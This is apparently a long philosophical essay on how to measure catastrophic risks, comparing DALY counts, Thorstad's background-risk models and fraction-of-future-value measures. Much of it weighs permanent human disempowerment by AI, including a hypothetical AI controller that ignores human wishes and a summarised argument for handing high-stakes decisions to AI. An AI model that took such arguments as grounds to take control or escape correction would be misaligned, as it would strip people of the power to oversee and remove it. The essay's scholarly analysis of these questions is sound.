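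The calculator leaves out catastrophes that kill no one. It includes disasters that kill many people and extinctions that kill everyone, but the team told a reader that it does not "model any kind of as-bad-as-extinction risks". A project that prevented permanent disempowerment would score zero unless it also prevented deaths. Using DALYs doesn't require this omission, since the team assigned DALY-equivalents to the suffering of chickens and could in principle do the same for people who lose control of their affairs. The team left out changes in the course of the future, which might matter hugely, because it saw no way to model them with any confidence.

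### If the danger never passes

Multiplying by 16 quadrillion assumes that if humanity survives this century's plague, it will last the full 1.6 million years. But something else might kill everyone in the next century or the one after. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) lists ignoring this background risk among the errors that inflate such estimates. He works out its effect in *High risk, low reward*.

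His simplest model gives every century the same value, v, and the same chance of extinction, r. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20 per cent per century, humanity's chances of surviving to the end of each successive century are 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on, which add up to an expected four centuries. A century with ten billion people contains 10¹² life-years, so the expected total is 4 × 10¹², or 1/4,000 of 16 quadrillion. Humanity can expect 1.6 million years only if the risk from all causes is about 1 in 16,000 per century.

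In this model, cutting this century's extinction risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, whatever r is. This is awkward for people who think extinction is likely, because a higher risk doesn't make the cut more valuable. It leaves more risk to remove, but it also shortens the future that the cut protects, and the two effects cancel out. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life.

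In Thorstad's model, if the risk of extinction stays at 20 per cent per century, an extinction this century would eliminate the present century and an expected four more, or 5 × 10¹² life-years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used 10¹⁶ for the biosecurity programme. With Thorstad's smaller number, each of their estimates of the cost per life-year saved by preventing extinction rises 2,000-fold.

| What the programme prevents | Cost per life-year as published | Cost with a 20 per cent extinction risk every century |
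|---|---|---|
| Attacks that kill 1–10 people | $25m–$250m | same |
| Attacks that kill 100–1,000 | $2.5m–$25m | same |
| Disasters that kill 10,000–100,000 | $250,000–$2.5m | same |
| Extinction, survey estimates | $0.125–$5 | $250–$10,000 |
| Extinction, laboratory estimates | $31–$1,600 | $62,500–$3.1m |
| Extinction, power-law estimates | $18–$50 | $36,000–$100,000 |

Preventing extinction is still more cost-effective than ordinary biosecurity on most of the estimates, though no longer on the lowest. It compares less well with other health spending. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, cite GiveWell's estimate that malaria nets save a life for about $5,000. At 50 years per life, that is $100 per life-year, cheaper than any extinction figure in the right-hand column. Preventing extinction therefore no longer has an astronomical advantage,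 although someone might find a much cheaper way to lower the risk than rebuilding the world's health systems.

Defenders of the multiplier can reply that later centuries will be worth more than this one because more people will live better lives, but even fast growth restores the advantage only if the risk is also low. Thorstad supposes that the value of a century rises with the square of its distance from now. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth 4.5 times as much as the present century if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and about 50,000 times as much if it is 0.2 per cent.

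A better reply is that the danger is temporary. On this view, humanity is in a time of perils, in which it has technology it cannot yet control, and the risk will fall sharply if it survives. If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01 per cent, a 10 per cent cut now is worth 160 centuries. If the danger lasts for fifty centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of one century. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. Almost any precaution is worth taking if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

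Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks neither explains how wisdom would cut the risk by the enormous factor required. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that most of the danger comes from new technology, and that safety research can add to it. For example, a system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth can also deflect them towards it.

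However, defenders don't need to be confident that the danger will pass. Suppose someone gives a 90 per cent chance to a constant risk of 20 per cent and a 10 per cent chance to the two-century version. The 10 per cent cut is then worth about 16 centuries on average, nearly all of it from the two-century version. A reader of Rethink Priorities' model similarly argued that most of the expected value lies in futures with very low long-term risk, even if they are unlikely. Another replied that people rarely give such futures a low enough probability, because they have no feeling for the difference between one in a hundred and one in 10⁴⁰. This reply seems right, and it means that the longer count, like DALY-equivalents, produces a ranking that depends on a number nobody can check.

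### If humanity never recovers its numbers

The multiplier also depends on the assumption that extinction is the only disaster with permanent effects. Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody. He thought killing the last 1 per cent made a greater difference than killing the first 99, because survivors could rebuild and repopulate the Earth. Alexandrie and Eden checked this assumption against the models economists use to explain population.

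Suppose a war kills half of humanity. If custom determines how many children people have, the survivors will have families of the usual size, and for as long as the custom lasts, the population will be half of what it would have been without the war. In the leading economic model, by Gary Becker and Robert Barro, the survivors have more capital each and their wages rise. They can afford more children, but the time they spend raising them now costs more in lost pay. With standard parameter values, the lost pay outweighs the higher income once the war kills more than about 13 per cent of people, and the population then falls even further below the path it would have followed without the war.

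After a catastrophe, the population recovers fully only in Thomas Malthus's model, in which natural resources limit its size. Each survivor has more land, so survivors have more children until the land is full. Most economists consider the model irrelevant to modern birth rates, which have fallen as incomes have risen, though Alexandrie and Eden accept that resource limits might return.

If the population never recovers, the war that kills half of humanity eliminates 8 quadrillion life-years and extinction eliminates 16 quadrillion. Extinction is still twice as bad, as it was in the ordinary count, because adding future people multiplies both losses by the same factor.

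The multiplier would then also apply to smaller losses. Alexandrie and Eden imagine spending $5,000 on bed nets to save a life and another $40,000 on capital. The $40,000 is about the world's average capital per person, so the extra person leaves everyone else's wages and wealth unchanged. Saving one person today then makes the population permanently larger by the same proportion. Assuming 10²⁴ people will live in the future, they calculate that $100 spent this way adds 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives, over a thousand times a published estimate for $100 spent on biosecurity. They warn readers not to take the result literally, because it requires one model of how parents behave to remain true indefinitely.

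That is hard to believe over 1.6 million years. Customs about family size have changed greatly in the past two centuries, so the effect of a single war could easily fade. But full recovery is also an assumption. Birth rates in many rich and middle-income countries are already too low to maintain the population, and survivors with the same habits would not rebuild it. The case for singling out extinction is weaker than the 40,000-fold multiplier suggests, though extinction, unlike a smaller loss, is certain to be permanent.

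### The same number of people, worse off

Adding later centuries brings some lock-ins into the count. The regime that denies a caste medical care causes 50 million DALYs a year, which would come to 80 trillion if it lasted for 1.6 million years. But a regime that kept ten billion people healthy, obedient and ignorant for the same period would cause no DALYs, because as many people would live, for as long and in as good health, as if they were free. AI systems that took control and looked after everyone well would also cause none, however many future people the count included.

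Rethink Priorities' calculator has this gap because the team assumes that future people will be as well off as people are now. A user could enter half the population to represent lives half as good, but would then have to judge how much of the future's value is lost, which cannot be determined by counting years.

Counting life-years can even make a takeover look beneficial. Thorstad mentions, but sets aside, the idea that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single controller. Suppose that such a controller bans dangerous research, ignores human wishes from then on, and lowers the risk of extinction from 20 per cent per century to 0.1 per cent. In his model, the expected future grows from 4 centuries to 999. With ten billion people alive throughout, that adds about 10¹⁵ life-years, even if all of those people hate living under the controller.

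## The case for scoring loss of human control separately

If an AI took control of human affairs and greatly lengthened people's lives, a count of life-years would show an enormous gain and no loss. Some people would keep that count and score the loss of control separately. An assessment of an AI threat would then have one line for deaths and illness and another for how much say over their own affairs people would lose, with no formula for converting one into the other. People who favour this think losing control is a different kind of harm from dying, though not necessarily a worse one, and that a figure in DALYs would misdescribe it.

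*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. This could happen while people survive and prosper. Handing decisions to AI doesn't qualify as long as people keep effective rights to decide, can replace the systems, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement.

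Suppose the same AI system governs two countries of ten million people each. It is wise and kind, and it asks people what they want and nearly always does it. In one country, voters can dismiss it at an election every five years, though they never have, because they like it. In the other, nobody can ever dismiss it. Daily life is identical in the two countries, so if one is better off, the reason must be the power to remove the government.

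### Forms of disempowerment

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales asks what it would mean for AI to disempower people, and distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement.

Bales's account of domination starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea that one person has power over another to the extent that they can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. Such power can be harmless. The philosopher Amy Allen gives the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and who plays where, with their consent and for their benefit. Bales uses "domination" only for illegitimate power over someone.

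Disenfranchisement happens when humanity as a whole, dictators as well as voters, loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Incapacitation is the loss of a different kind of power, the capacity to do a broad range of things. Bales takes this sense of power from Hanna Pitkin and Peter Morriss, and concentrates on the capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and some purpose.

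People could suffer one of these forms of disempowerment without the others. Bales imagines humans running a flourishing society on Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would have no say in most of what happened, but people's own lives could go as well as ever. He leaves somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, and he mostly sets aside how bad each form is.

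DALYs would capture severe incapacitation, because people without food or shelter fall ill. A separate score is needed mainly for domination and disenfranchisement. In the country without elections, people can build better lives than almost anyone alive today, but they have no power over the direction of their society beyond what the AI allows.

### The value of governing oneself

One argument for caring about loss of human control is that running one's own life is part of what makes it a good life. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) defines autonomy as the capacity to determine the course of one's life from one's own motives, without external control. This includes acting on desires about what kind of person to be, such as a smoker's desire to stop wanting cigarettes. The paper concludes that no reward can adequately compensate for losing autonomy.

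The claim that nothing could compensate for losing control seems too strong. People join armies and monasteries, giving up a good deal of control for pay or purpose, and few of us think they are all making a mistake. Most of them can eventually leave, unlike people who are permanently disempowered, but that difference doesn't show that permanent loss is beyond all compensation. Separate scoring doesn't depend on the claim, because someone can accept that control and health trade off against each other and still doubt that there is one correct exchange rate between them.

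Another argument concerns citizens' standing with one another. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that people in a community of equals authorise their leaders conditionally and can withdraw that authority. If everyone regards an AI system's judgement as superintelligent, nobody is in a position to resist it, and people defer to it blindly. They then lose one of the supports of self-respect, the sense that their claims count because they make them. The paper argues against making the AI's conclusions binding, but not against using AI to help a society work out what it wants.

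This argument is also a problem for the country with elections. If its voters trust the AI so completely that they would never overrule it, their vote gives them less control than it appears to. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) raises a related problem, based on John Rawls's view that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. People can hardly assess reasons they cannot follow, and an election does not make those reasons easier to follow. The right to dismiss the government is therefore only part of self-government, though it is the part that the test case isolates.

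### At the mercy of a kind master

The best-developed case against a benevolent AI ruler comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy. Isaiah Berlin divided freedom into negative freedom, being unobstructed by others, and positive freedom, being your own master. *Digital Domination* (2025) explains that republicans thought this division missed an important kind of unfreedom. A slave with an indulgent master might do as he pleases all his life, but only because the master lets him.

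Philip Pettit, the leading modern republican theorist, holds that one person dominates another to the extent that they can arbitrarily interfere in some of the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if the person subjected to it does not control it. A law can therefore restrict citizens without dominating them if they control the lawmakers. A master who never interferes with his slave still dominates him because he could interfere.

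*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) sets out the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that we should not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist. He reasons that we should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us, and a superintelligence would be able to interfere in our choices without our control. Sparrow accepts that such a system might consult people before acting, as a good government does. But citizens can, as a last resort, overthrow their government, and they could not overthrow a superintelligence.

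Pettit also tests freedom informally by asking whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Nobody in the country without elections could do this with government officials, however politely the officials treated them.

Luck objects that the same reasoning applies to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and no one could remove God from power, so Sparrow's argument implies that we should hope God does not exist. Many people, including some who don't believe in God, hope that God does exist. Luck adds that Pettit once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he described.

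Luck proposes that we should want to be free, but not so free that nobody could stop us for the right reasons. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that decides to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten it. An AI that can never act against human interests lets the attack go ahead, so the future is clearly better with an AI that can act against them and prevents the attack. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should dominate their children as little as possible but cannot give up that power entirely, because children would lose the care and intimacy they need.

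These examples show that other goods can outweigh freedom from domination, but not that domination is harmless. Luck accepts that people under a friendly superintelligence would be less free. Bales similarly thinks that power can dominate people even when it happens to benefit them, and that the harm then has to be weighed against the benefit. Separate scores suit this view because they would show what people had given up for an AI ruler, while a single net figure would show only that the ruler was worth having. The comparison with parents is also limited, because children grow up and leave home.

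### Mistakes that nobody can undo

People who see no value in self-government for its own sake may still want to keep it in case a governing AI gets something wrong. Hélène Landemore has argued that groups whose members think differently can reason better together than individual experts, but *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* points out that she assumed both the groups and the experts were human, so her result may not hold against a superintelligence. Voters can still be useful with much less ability than the AI, as long as they notice when a policy is hurting them and can stop it.

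Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the AI adopts a seriously harmful policy and never recognises the mistake. If voters always reverse such a policy at the next election, the country with elections can expect to spend at most five of the next hundred years under one. In the country without elections, the first mistake is permanent, so it can expect to spend about 37 of those years under a harmful policy, and the proportion keeps rising after that.

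In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that people correct a society's course by striking, boycotting firms and choosing what to buy and where to work, as well as by voting. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour. Even the worst regimes relied on people's work, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. A state that runs on AI labour would not depend on its people in this way. Kulveit and colleagues therefore count it as an enormous loss if people can no longer direct resources towards their own ends, even if they stay prosperous and their quality of life never falls.

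Giving the AI good character doesn't remove the difficulty. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues that virtuous and extremely capable AI systems need not try to reduce our wellbeing, but that whether we continued to flourish would not be entirely up to us. It also argues that an AI built to comply with human authorities is less likely to threaten humanity's existence, but easier to push into other kinds of unsafe behaviour.

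The expected health burden can include the danger of uncorrected mistakes only when those mistakes harm health, as a mistake about vaccines would. It would not change if an AI let a language die out, forbade a religion or ended research it considered pointless while everyone remained in good health. People's ability to correct an AI is therefore worth recording even for someone who thinks control has no value of its own.

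### If everyone is content

The opposing view is that a measure of welfare should record how well people's lives go for them, and in both countries they go very well. Suppose the people without elections know exactly what kind of government they have, have thought about it, and say they are happy. Recording a large loss for them implies that they are worse off than they believe. That is rather paternalistic, which conflicts with the theory's emphasis on self-government. Some people would even choose such a life. Luck quotes Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who looked forward to humans becoming the family pet and being taken care of.

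It is also hard to say what each person has lost. One vote among millions almost never decides an election, so a citizen of the country with elections has hardly more influence over the government than her neighbour across the border. Most people in history lived under rulers they could not remove, and we don't usually think this took most of the value out of their lives. They could still control their work, their friendships and their families, and an AI government might give people far more control over those than they have now.

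Some philosophers reject the republican idea of freedom altogether. *Digital Domination* mentions Ian Carter among those who prefer to define freedom as the absence of interference. On this kind of view, someone's power over you matters to the extent that they are likely to use it. People are almost completely free if the AI will almost certainly never interfere against their wishes. The view also avoids republicanism's odd implication that you are unfree merely because a large enough group of your neighbours could overpower you if they agreed to.

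Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that humans should give up most high-stakes decisions once AI systems are aligned, coherent, well tested and able to reflect on morality. In an interview with the research organisation Forethought, he discussed why he thinks locking in current human values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale. If he is right, a score that treats every transfer of power to AI as a loss will sometimes count a benefit as a harm.

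The argument from contentment is weakest when the government can make people content. Bales cites Steven Lukes's point that influencing what people want and believe is one way to exercise power. An AI that ran the schools and the news could probably make people satisfied with almost anything, so their satisfaction would be poor evidence that they had lost nothing. This reply fails if we stipulate that the AI never manipulates anyone. People who have thought hard about that case still disagree, and asking the citizens more questions would not settle the disagreement.

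The argument that a single vote has very little influence is less convincing. Ten million voters can together dismiss a government, even though one voter can't, and people in a country without elections lack this joint power. Adding up each person's tiny influence leaves it out.

Adelstein's proposal is closer to the case for separate scoring than it first appears. It depends heavily on his conditions, and if people misjudge whether an AI has met them, they will want their power back. The interview also covers whether a handoff should be reversible. A handoff that people could actually reverse would not be permanent disempowerment as Sienicki and Sienicki define it, so a score based on their definition would penalize only irreversible handoffs.

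### What existing measures would record

A measure that registers the loss of control should give different results for the two countries. DALYs give the same result for both, and several broader measures do only slightly better.

Capability measures come from the economist Amartya Sen's idea that we should judge people's lives by what they are able to do and be. These measures seem promising because someone can be content and still lack abilities. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) applies the idea to AI and counts domination as a moral failure, but it describes domination as shaping another person's choices to serve one's own goals, without regard for that person's conception of a good life. The kind AI government supports people's own plans, so it would not dominate them in this sense, although it would in Pettit's.

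Health economists in Britain developed a family of capability questionnaires called ICECAP. The adult version has five questions, on feeling settled and secure, love and friendship, independence, achievement, and enjoyment. People answer each question by choosing one of four levels. For independence, the levels range from being completely independent to being unable to be independent at all. The researchers convert the answers to a score between 0 (no capability) and 1 (full capability), using weights based on a survey of the public.

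In both countries, most people would probably choose the top level on every question, for a score of 1. The question about independence makes people think of managing their daily lives rather than politics. Depending on how they read it, a few people in the country without elections might decide that nobody there is completely independent, or they might feel less secure, and their scores would drop.

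A wellbeing-year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. The UK Treasury has accepted the unit for appraising policies since 2021. If the AI raises average satisfaction from 7 to 8, each country gains ten million WELLBYs a year. Suppose a tenth of the people in the country without elections resent not having them enough to rate their satisfaction one point lower. Their country's gain falls to nine million, which is still large. If they later get used to the arrangement, the gain returns to ten million, though they have no more power than before. WELLBYs therefore reflect a loss of control only while it makes people less satisfied.

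The UK's National Risk Register is closer to separate scoring. For each emergency, officials estimate how likely it is and score the effects of a reasonable worst case on human welfare, behaviour, the economy, essential services, the environment, security and international relations. A cyberattack that stops all card payments can therefore get a high score even if nobody falls ill. But the country without elections has a growing economy, and every service works. A violent seizure of power would presumably have scored under security when it happened, but the register has no heading for living under a government that nobody can remove. The 2023 edition also classed AI itself as a chronic, or long-term, risk, which these scores don't cover.

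A register could add a separate heading for loss of human control. Officials would ask which decisions people can no longer override, how many people this affects, and how long it would take them to regain control, if they could at all. The country with elections would score near the bottom of this scale and its neighbour at the top. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* similarly assesses proposals to let a superintelligence govern, using six dimensions that include legitimacy, accountability and non-domination.

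These are largely questions of fact, which is a considerable advantage over a DALY-equivalent. Adelstein and Sparrow would disagree widely about how bad it is to live under an irremovable AI, but they could agree that it is irremovable. Real cases would be harder to score than the imaginary one. For example, officials might well disagree about whether voters were in control in a country that still held elections but would starve without its AI systems.

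### Who does the weighing

A minister given separate scores must still weigh them against each other. Suppose she can fund only one of two programmes. The first would prevent two million DALYs. The second would lower the chance of permanently losing control to AI by 0.1 percentage points. If she picks the second, she is acting as if preventing an otherwise certain loss of control were worth at least as much as preventing two billion DALYs. Her decision implies a weight that the scores left out, and she may never have written it down. Her successor might act on a weight ten times smaller without anyone noticing.

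This is a real drawback, and Murray's common unit was meant to avoid it. A DALY-equivalent for lost control would be a guess, but one that critics could see and challenge.

Separate scores would leave ministers, rather than researchers, to guess how much weight loss of control should have relative to deaths. Voters can dismiss a minister but not the staff of a research institute, and it would be odd to let people the public does not choose decide the value of self-government. Ministers could also be required to publish their reasons, which would remove much of the secrecy. Some choices need no weights because one option is better on both scores. For instance, keeping manual controls for the power grid would make both mass deaths and a permanent takeover less likely.

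An AI controller that ignores human wishes but makes extinction far less likely is much harder to judge. Separate scores would show a vast gain in life-years and a total, permanent loss of control, and reasonable people would disagree about which mattered more.

Keeping the scores apart is also difficult in practice. The National Risk Register includes a chart with one axis for likelihood and one for impact, so officials have to combine their scores into a single level of impact for each risk, which means choosing weights. Readers like such charts for the same reason they like DALYs.

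Governments could instead set a limit on the acceptable chance of irreversible loss of control, rule out any policy that exceeded it, and choose among the rest by their effects on health. This would keep the judgement about acceptable risk in one place where the public could see it. But a policy slightly over the limit would be forbidden however many lives it saved, and the danger to human control from any policy slightly under it would be ignored.

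## The case for measuring how much of the future's value is lost

Extinction and a permanently bad social order (a "lock-in") both destroy value the future would otherwise have contained. On one view, the right measure of a catastrophe is the share of that value it destroys. Extinction destroys all of it, and a lock-in might destroy 10 per cent or 99 per cent, so both fall on one scale. A minister would not have to weigh a score for deaths against a score for lost control, but someone would have to estimate how good the future could have been.

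### From extinction to lost value

The measure grew out of attempts to define existential catastrophe, which began with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). The paper sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a fatal crash is personal and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

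An outcome can be terminal without killing anyone. Bostrom counted a lifetime prison sentence as terminal for a person, and permanent enslavement as terminal for a people. Besides sudden extinction, which he called a "bang", he described a "whimper", in which civilisation drifts until the things we value have almost disappeared, and a "shriek", in which our technologically advanced descendants realise only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. Locking in one group's values could be a shriek.

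Bostrom's definition leaves out anything humanity could recover from. He classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as endurable, though extremely horrible. *Endgame Philosophy* objects that genocide can't qualify either, because it targets one people rather than everyone. Both would cause an enormous number of DALYs, so a burden count would include them, but it would miss permanent losses that leave people healthy, which Bostrom's definition can include.

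Many people use "existential risk" more narrowly, to mean extinction alone. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* observed that this usage was more common among writers, and cited a Cambridge research centre that defined an existential risk as a threat to the existence of our entire species.

In 2013 Bostrom reworded the second half of his definition to refer to humanity's potential for "desirable future development", and tied that potential to technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out that, under this definition, if people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology, that would count as an existential catastrophe, just as near-term extinction in a nuclear war would.

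Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* has a shorter definition of existential catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The definition doesn't mention extinction because extinction is one way of destroying that potential. It doesn't mention technology either. Ord leaves what humanity's potential is to be worked out in a long period of collective reflection, after the worst dangers have passed.

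In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves asks what humanity's "potential" could mean. One possible meaning is the best future that is still possible. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but has a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. The takeover is surely a catastrophe, yet potential in this sense has not fallen, because the best future is still possible. Defining potential as what we could expect if humanity acted as well as it could doesn't help, because the problem with a permanent dictatorship is that humanity won't act that well.

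Greaves concludes that what matters is how much an event raises the probability of worse futures, so she prefers to define an existential catastrophe by expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. On her definition, an existential catastrophe permanently removes a large fraction of the value we could otherwise have expected from humanity's future. The fraction is measured against immediate, painless extinction, which counts as losing everything. Greaves suggests that "large" could mean 90 per cent or 50 per cent, and thinks some vagueness is appropriate because the concept is vague.

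Greaves also distinguishes a catastrophe from the discovery that it has happened. In another of her examples, only the inner circle of a dictatorship knows that AI has made it permanent, and everyone else still hopes it will end. If the public later finds out, people will rightly become more pessimistic, but the discovery won't have made the future any worse. Her measure therefore depends on what an event would cause, not on what it would be evidence of.

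### Scoring a lock-in

The fraction of value lost is

f = (expected value before − expected value after) / (expected value before − value after extinction)

and the expected loss from a threat is its probability times this fraction, p × f.

The mild lock-in, in which everyone gets good medical care under an intolerant doctrine that nobody can ever change, causes no DALYs. Its damage can be measured on a scale where extinction scores 0 and the best future humanity could realistically hope for scores 100. If the lock-in lowers the future's expected score from 40 to 10, the fraction lost is (40 − 10)/(40 − 0), or 75 per cent. If it has a 2 per cent chance of happening this century, the expected loss is 1.5 per cent of the future's expected value. A 1 per cent chance of extinction has an expected loss of only 1 per cent, so the lock-in ranks higher.

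The result also depends on how likely the regime is to last. If it has a 1 per cent chance of falling, after which the expected score returns to 40, the score after the lock-in is 10.3 and the fraction of value lost is still about 74 per cent. If it has a 50 per cent chance of falling, the score is 25 and the fraction lost is 37.5 per cent. The expected loss is then 0.75 per cent, which is less than the expected loss from extinction.

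*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines scores such as 40 and 10 by gambles. You would score the locked-in society at 10 if you thought it exactly as good as a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. The best feasible future here means one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. People can try to make such comparisons, though not every moral view allows them, and two thoughtful people might well score the same society at 1 and 80.

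### Surviving and flourishing

*No Easy Eutopia* is part of "Better Futures", a series of essays that the research organisation Forethought published in August 2025. "Better Futures" argues that humanity could survive and still miss out on most of the value it could have achieved.

The basic argument comes from *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), which treats the expected value of the future as approximately S × F. Surviving, S, is the probability that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, that would leave the future worth roughly nothing. Flourishing, F, is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

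The philosopher William MacAskill illustrates this with a survival chance (S) of 0.8 and a flourishing score (F) of 0.1, figures close to his own views. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise S to 1 and add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Raising F to 1 would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would add as much value as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

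The ratio depends heavily on the inputs. It is 361 if S is 95 per cent and F is 5 per cent. In a discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill noted that flourishing has the greater scale as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 90 per cent, though the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises. If the risk is 90 per cent and F is 10 per cent, solving either problem would add the same amount, 9 per cent.

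The argument works only if there is reason to think F is low. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived amid moral catastrophes such as slavery, often without seeing that anything was wrong. They then imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live in freedom, peace and abundance. Even this society might be making a moral mistake that its citizens never notice, such as mistreating digital minds, filling the universe with the wrong kind of life, or banning the most valuable experiences.

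A single flaw can remove most of the future's value if that value is a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than a sum. With five factors, a future that scores 0.9 on four and 0.1 on the fifth has a total score below 0.07. In a toy model, Moorhouse and MacAskill draw each of five factors at random between 0 and 1. The average future then scores 0.03, and only about one in a thousand scores above 0.48. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model would have to include futures worse than extinction, which factors between 0 and 1 rule out.

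People can still reach a small target if they aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but engineers found them. The essay argues that most people are unlikely to converge on the right moral view, because people who start from slightly different values and reflect for a long time may reach very different conclusions. It presents partial agreement, combined with trade between people with different values, as more promising. After working through these arguments, MacAskill estimated that the future would achieve 5 to 10 per cent of its possible value if humanity survived, up from less than 1 per cent in an earlier book.

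A lock-in could rival extinction in how much value it destroys. Suppose the 10 per cent consists of a one-in-ten chance of a nearly ideal future, reached through centuries of argument and compromise, and a nine-in-ten chance of a future worth very little by comparison. A lock-in that ended the argument early would remove the chance of a nearly ideal future, and with it almost all of the future's expected value, even if every citizen lived comfortably into old age.

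But the 72 per cent in MacAskill's example is the gap between the future he expects and the best one. Greaves's measure doesn't count that gap as a loss, because it records only a fall from what was already likely. She accepts that her definition of existential catastrophe excludes outcomes that were almost certain anyway, since they hardly change the expected value. If everyone foresaw the country's forty-year drift into dependence on AI, the final loss of control would barely lower the expected value, though it might be a huge loss compared with the best the country could have done. By contrast, locking in common-sense utopia would be a gain for anyone who had expected something worse. Anyone ranking catastrophes has to choose one of these comparisons and state which it is.

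### How demanding to be about the future

The weakest premise in the argument is that reasonable moral views are what Moorhouse and MacAskill call fussy, meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. On an easygoing view, common-sense utopia might score 0.8. If S and F are both 0.8, eliminating the risk of catastrophe is worth as much as making the future ideal, 16 per cent each, and the 36-fold advantage disappears.

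Defining value by gambles makes this premise hard to accept. Anyone who scores common-sense utopia below 0.1 must prefer a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction to a guarantee that a hundred billion people will live wonderful lives. I suspect very few people would take that gamble, and Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that such preferences can seem bizarre.

They defend the premise by arguing that the alternatives are worse. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. An easygoing view therefore needs a ceiling on value. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small for the ceiling to make a practical difference.

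If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad. It could total them separately, with a limit on each. If one star system of happy people gets more than halfway to the limit on good, then one star system of misery gets more than halfway to the limit on bad, and would cancel over half the value of even a civilisation spanning billions of galaxies. Alternatively, the view could subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. A future with a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of equal happiness would then be worth nothing, but adding one happy star system would make it a mostly great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible and conclude that fussy views are more likely to be right.

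These are real problems for easygoing views, but they arise in cases about millions of galaxies, where nobody's intuitions deserve much trust. Fussy views have strange implications for a choice that is much easier to understand, between a wonderful society and probable extinction. It isn't clear why the problems for easygoing views should count for more.

Someone who is unsure between the views doesn't get a stable answer either. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three utilitarian views that score common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. With equal confidence in each, the average is about 0.53. But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views, a choice they call arbitrary. They compare a safe option, with a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, and a risky one, with a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent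 chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. One way of putting the views on a common scale strongly favours the safe option, another slightly favours it, and a third favours the risky one.

MacAskill himself thinks the strongest argument against the series is that improving the future may be much less tractable than preventing catastrophe. This objection matters a great deal when choosing projects, but less when ranking threats by size.

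### Whose ideal future?

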